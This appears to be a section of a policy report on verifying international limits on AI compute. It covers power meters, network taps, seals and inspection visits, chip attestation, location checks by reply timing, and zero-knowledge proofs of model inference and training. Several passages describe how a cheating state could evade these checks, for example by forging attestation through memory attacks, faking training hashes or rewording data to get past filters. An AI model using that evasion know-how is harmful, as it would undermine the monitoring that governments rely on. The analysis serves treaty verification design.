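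A meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of operation, which the operator chooses. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that a meter alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. They also found a schedule that could actually hide 41 percent. When inspectors could rerun declared work and impose further restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent at best. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach the draft agreement's training cap in about 20 days. Inspectors can therefore use power meters to decide where to look, but cannot enforce a cap with them alone.

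### Cameras, seals and prototypes

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to guard material that hardly moves, but technicians in a data centre constantly open the racks. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure from Meta's training of Llama 3 of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or nearly five a day among 10,000 chips. Inspectors could not return to reseal a rack after each repair. They would do better to seal the taps, the sensors and the audit room, and to point cameras at those and at the places where cables enter the building.

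In a draft paper, Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras can fully stop a highly capable state from tampering with hardware. The draft therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards of varied backgrounds physically monitor the equipment, and that inspectors also visit at random. A cheating state can practise its attack on copies of the equipment, but in the real data centre it has to defeat all the protections together, and it fails if inspectors catch it even once.

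The parts already exist. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because regulators require accurate records. When Cankaya and colleagues published their design for the complete system in June 2026, they had simulated parts of it but not built the device. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

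Amodo reported in summer 2026 that it was building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on one rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring methods and publishes the results, including failures. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on such methods. None of these was a trial in a full-size data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

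### Which stages need a foreigner

According to Cankaya's draft, a complete design must also secure each stage of a device's life, but the draft does not specify how. Some stages need a foreign inspector on site, while others could take place in the inspector's own country.

| Stage | What happens | Inspector in the host state? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Each side publishes its designs, and the other takes sample devices apart | No |
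| Manufacture | The inspecting side builds the devices, and the host dismantles a few chosen at random | No |
| Installation | Host technicians connect the devices while inspectors trace the cables and apply seals | Yes, for a week or two |
| Reference recordings | Inspectors watch the host run each kind of declared work | Yes, on several days, and again when the work or the chips change |
| Tamper checks | Inspectors examine seals and cabling and take some parts to a laboratory | Yes, at short notice |
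| Repair | Host staff fit a sealed spare in front of a camera | Yes, within days, to check the spare |
| Removal | The host wipes the device, and inspectors confirm that nobody has altered it | Preferably, for a day |

Installation matters most, because one cable that bypasses the tap would make all the later hashes nearly useless. Inspectors would have to check the wiring against the building plans for connections the plans don't show. Removal matters least, because a tap that erased its secret key when anyone opened it would be of little use to the host. The tap signs its hashes with that key so that the inspecting side knows where they came from.

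Repairs could cause the most disputes. When a tap that forwards traffic breaks, the traffic is interrupted, and Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips can earn $100,000 a day by answering queries. An operator losing that much would not wait for a foreign technician's visa. Inspectors would have to leave approved spares under seal at each site, and the agreement would have to specify how long the data centre may run on a spare that nobody has checked.

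### Visits instead of permanent posts

The earlier staffing example needed 192 people to keep two posts filled around the clock at each of 20 data centres. With monitoring devices, a team could visit the sites instead of staying at them. The numbers below are assumptions, since no such system has operated.

- Six tamper checks a year, each with four people for three days, take 72 person-days per site.
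- Four further visits for repairs and new reference recordings, each with two people for three days, take 24.
- Twenty sites therefore need 1,920 person-days a year. If travel and preparation double this, the work takes about 18 people with 220 working days each.
- Installing the devices, with six people at each site for ten days, would need about 11 more people in the first year.

Visits would replace about nine-tenths of the permanent posts, as long as cameras and seals protected the equipment between visits. If governments did not trust the cameras and seals and wanted one foreign guard at each site around the clock, they would need 96 more people. Those guards could come from third countries, since they would not need AI expertise or access to the data.

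Most of the 18 visitors would be technicians. The teams would need network engineers who can trace optical fibre, electricians who can fit and calibrate current probes, and hardware-security specialists who can recognise an altered circuit board. At least one person would need to know enough about running AI models to tell whether the host was performing the declared task during a reference recording. These skills are common outside frontier AI companies, so most of the visitors could come from neutral countries. The visitors would need standing visas, because applying before each tamper check would warn the host that inspectors were coming.

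## Chip attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Monitoring devices need people to install them and check their seals, but researchers are also developing methods that only require sending messages across the border. A chip can sign a report on the software it runs, a server can time the chip's replies to calculate the farthest away it could be, and a company can prove a fact about its model without revealing the model.

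### A signed report from the chip

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs a report containing the hash. The manufacturer also issues certificates for these keys, so somebody in another country can confirm that a genuine chip signed the report (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). An inspector can include a random number in each request so the host can't reuse an old report.

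Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who want to keep their data hidden from the cloud company. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's newest chips release the keys for a session only after the chip's report has passed the customer's check. Governments could use the same feature under an AI agreement. Suppose two governments had read the source code of a program that only answers queries with one approved model, and had calculated the program's hash. If a chip in Shanghai sent that hash to an inspector in Washington, the inspector would know that the chip had loaded the approved program.

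The inspector would not know whether a flaw in the program let the operator use it for something else. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's version of the technology, warns that attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is correct. The inspector would also learn nothing about chips that send no reports.

The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, which knows the signing keys or the secrets behind them and could certify a false report. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Nvidia had not done this for the US government, and Americans would have the same doubt about Huawei. Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers a severe security problem for checks built into chips. They suggest scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design, but list this as an unsolved research problem. Governments may also have to replace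 insecure chips that are already in use.

### What the owner of the building can do

In 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open a server and attach a device to its memory can extract secrets from the area the chip is supposed to protect. On some designs these secrets include the signing key, which lets the attacker forge attestation reports. Sakurai writes that a real fix would require changes to the processor and considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

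Manufacturers had never promised protection against this. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design protects against a cloud company that misuses its control of the software, but assumes the company won't attack the hardware in its own building. That assumption is reasonable for a bank renting servers, because a cloud company caught attacking its hardware would lose its customers. Under an AI agreement, the host state controls the building, and it is the party the inspectors suspect.

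Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine should certify the chip's unique number as one of its own, which adds about five milliseconds to each check. A customer then knows that the machine is in a guarded data centre rather than an attacker's workshop, but an inspector would learn only that it belongs to the host.

Unique signing keys would still make cheating more laborious. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one chip, so a host could not use a key stolen from one server to forge reports for the others. To disguise a large training run, a host would have to open many machines. But it could do so before the inspectors arrived and leave no device behind for them to find. Inspectors would need to know that nobody had tampered with the servers since they left the factory, which again requires seals, cameras and visits.

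*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should accept hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear seals do, instead of waiting for hardware that nobody can tamper with. A chip that counted its own operations would be the most direct way to check a training cap. The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a counter and another four years to get it into enough chips. If companies started now, inspectors could not rely on the counter before about 2032.

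### Timing a chip's replies

A chip's report does not show where the chip is, but the speed of light limits how far away it can be. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km, but an inspector could not be sure that the host had used fibre all the way.

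A slow network, or a host that delays a chip's replies, makes the chip seem farther away than it is. A host can make it seem nearer only by stealing the chip's key and answering from somewhere closer. Timing the replies can therefore show that a chip is inside a region, but not that it is outside one.

The region may be very large. A circle with a 1,500 km radius around Shanghai includes Beijing, Hong Kong, Seoul and Taipei. Inspectors can narrow the region by using several landmarks, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still rates the precision as relatively low. This precision may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing. Confirming which building the chip is in requires a visit or a video inspection.

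Honest replies also vary in speed, so the inspector has to allow for the slowest normal one. A cheater can use this slack to forward the question to a chip much further away. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that the reply doesn't pass through the host's software. In simulations of a mobile network with no other traffic, this reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel about 260 km through fibre and back. The system rejected every attempt to forward the question from 300 km away, whereas ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 km. It would require new chips and trustworthy base stations, but in China or the United States the host controls the mobile network. A government might do better to put landmarks in its embassy and consulates, which the host may not enter.

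Washington wants location checks for a different reason, which is to find smuggled American chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require them for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, as Avellar notes. By November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the Act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia then announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to use its software to confirm their chips' identity and location, as IANS reported in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

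These measures would give an AI agreement some practical experience to build on. But they apply to American chips abroad, while a US-China agreement would also need replies from Chinese chips in China and American chips at home. Avellar adds that timing reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. A stockpile of switched-off chips would be undetectable until somebody plugged it in, and even then the host could keep it off the network.

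### How to prove something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

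An AI company can do something similar with arithmetic. It first publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations. Checking them one by one would mean repeating the work, so the checker uses random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. One common technique halves the number of terms in a sum with each challenge, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 challenges. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) find in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that checking a proof takes seconds at most in many systems, but producing one takes a lot of computation.

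### Proofs about running a model

The computing time needed for proofs has fallen quickly. An earlier system called zkLLM needed nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single H100 proved about 110 tokens a second, using 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number.

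Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the proof for a 1,000-token request is 19 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, adds that the team had a computer check the mathematics behind the protocol, but does not promise that the running program matches it exactly, so a government would want its own experts to examine the program.

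*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a cheaper system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, in tests on models of about 30 billion parameters. It costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. It is not zero-knowledge, because each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Solberg also points out that FlashProve by default checks only the one token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but to a looser standard.

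Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the usual rounding on AI chips can vary from run to run. In Solberg's test, the converted model chose the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time and scored almost as well on standard exams. A company would have to serve this version to its customers for the proofs to cover the calculations behind the answers they receive.

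At these proving speeds, a data centre would need at least 70 times as many chips to prove every answer, which is impractical. Proving 1 percent of the answers would still add 70 to 95 percent to its computing. But inspectors need to check only a fixed number of randomly chosen answers. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the sample size in the earlier example, in about 47 minutes.

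Proofs could therefore replace rerunning sampled work, which would require a small cluster trusted by both sides. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's draft design, would switch to proofs if they become practical, but would keep the physical monitoring. Inspectors would still have to draw the sample from a network tap's hashes, because otherwise the operator could prove only its honest answers.

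Foreign evaluators would benefit sooner, because they need no tap to check whether the model they are testing is the one the company committed to. If customers received proofs against the same commitment, someone could detect a company giving evaluators a tamer model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

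### Proofs about training

Training is much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every adjustment to the weights. For models of three to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of further training takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A frontier run has millions of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, 10,000 H100s could reach the training cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement in 28 hours, but would need about 1,600 years to prove the run.

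One way around this is to prove how well the finished model performs, regardless of how the company trained it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score on them. It cannot tune the model to the questions, because changing the weights would break the commitment. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, though these parts of the prototype were timed separately.

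This suits a rule that requires safety tests before release, but the company still sees the questions, so the auditor can use each set only once.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a random sample of the training steps instead. The company commits in advance to its data, starting weights and model design, and publishes hashes of its intermediate results as it trains. The auditor later picks some steps, and the company reruns them and proves that they match. This would add an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run, mainly because the chips must give identical results every time. A working prototype could exist by mid-2029.

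The proposal is a blueprint with 13 open problems, and nobody has measured the whole system. It does not yet cover models that use only part of their weights for each token, which many leading models do, or the reinforcement learning that often follows the main training run. It also needs the auditor to install a network tap. Without one, a company could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. An attested network card could replace the tap, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that only physical taps would withstand a well-resourced opponent.

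### Second ledgers and false entries

A proof about an AI computation can be valid even if the records it covers are false or the company also ran undeclared computations. A company could prove every step of a permitted training run in one building while it trained a forbidden model in another. No calculation on declared chips can establish that there are no undeclared ones, so the search for hidden sites would have to continue.

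The commitment to the training data is only a fingerprint of whatever the company fed in, so the proof does not establish that a file labeled "medical textbooks" contains medical textbooks. The company could also prove that it had run an agreed filter over the data, for example one that looks for instructions on making pathogens. But the filter would catch only what its designers had thought of, and a company that knew how it worked could reword the text to get past it.

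### The warhead that inspectors may not see

Nuclear researchers faced a similar problem before AI companies did. To verify that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, inspectors have to measure them, but detailed measurements would reveal how to build a warhead. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method for this in *Nature*.

The inspectors need a reference warhead that they believe is real, perhaps because they took it from a randomly chosen missile on duty. The host takes two sets of neutron detectors and secretly preloads both with the negative of the reference warhead's image. The inspectors decide which set goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead due for dismantling. When neutrons pass through a real warhead, its image fills in the negative and every detector shows the same count, whereas a dummy leaves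 a visible pattern. If the host had loaded one set to suit a dummy, the inspectors would put it behind the wrong object half the time, so the host's chance of going undetected through ten rounds would be about one in 1,000.

In 2016 researchers showed with ordinary metal objects that the physics of zero-knowledge warhead inspection works, but no treaty has used the method. It protects the host's secrets from inspectors, but they would still have to be on site to choose the reference warhead, watch both warheads all the way to the measuring room, assign the detectors and make sure that nobody swapped anything.

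Zero-knowledge proofs can do more for AI than for warheads, because a model is made of numbers and an inspector can check a proof about it from abroad. But the host supplies those numbers, just as it supplies the object in a neutron image, so someone still has to establish that they came from the chips in the building. For AI, that means tracing a few cables once and checking seals several times a year. This is less work than following every warhead from its missile, but inspectors still have to enter the country.

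### Which access steps remain

| Method | Removes | Eases | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Travel for routine checks of which program a chip has loaded | Contact with records, since reports can replace some logs | Site access, to check that nobody has opened the machines |
| Timed replies | Travel to confirm that a chip is still in the same region | Site access, since inspectors can recount chips less often | Site access, to confirm the building and find chips that are switched off |
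| Proofs about running a model | Most reading of customers' conversations and all copying of weights | Departure with the findings, since the proof leaves over the network | Site access, to install and check network taps |
| Proofs about training, if they work at full scale | Most reading of training code and data | Export licences, since the inspector never sees the code | Site access for taps, and the search for undeclared chips |

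None of the four can replace an interview. An engineer might know of a second training run in another building, which the proofs would leave out, and inspectors would still need permission to meet that engineer.

All four also need the host's continuing cooperation. A government can stop sending proofs as easily as it can stop issuing visas, but it would find the decision harder to disguise. When Russia barred American inspectors in 2022, it could point to closed airspace and visa trouble. Sending a proof requires neither a flight nor a visa, so a host that stopped would have to find a technical excuse, which the other side's engineers could examine.
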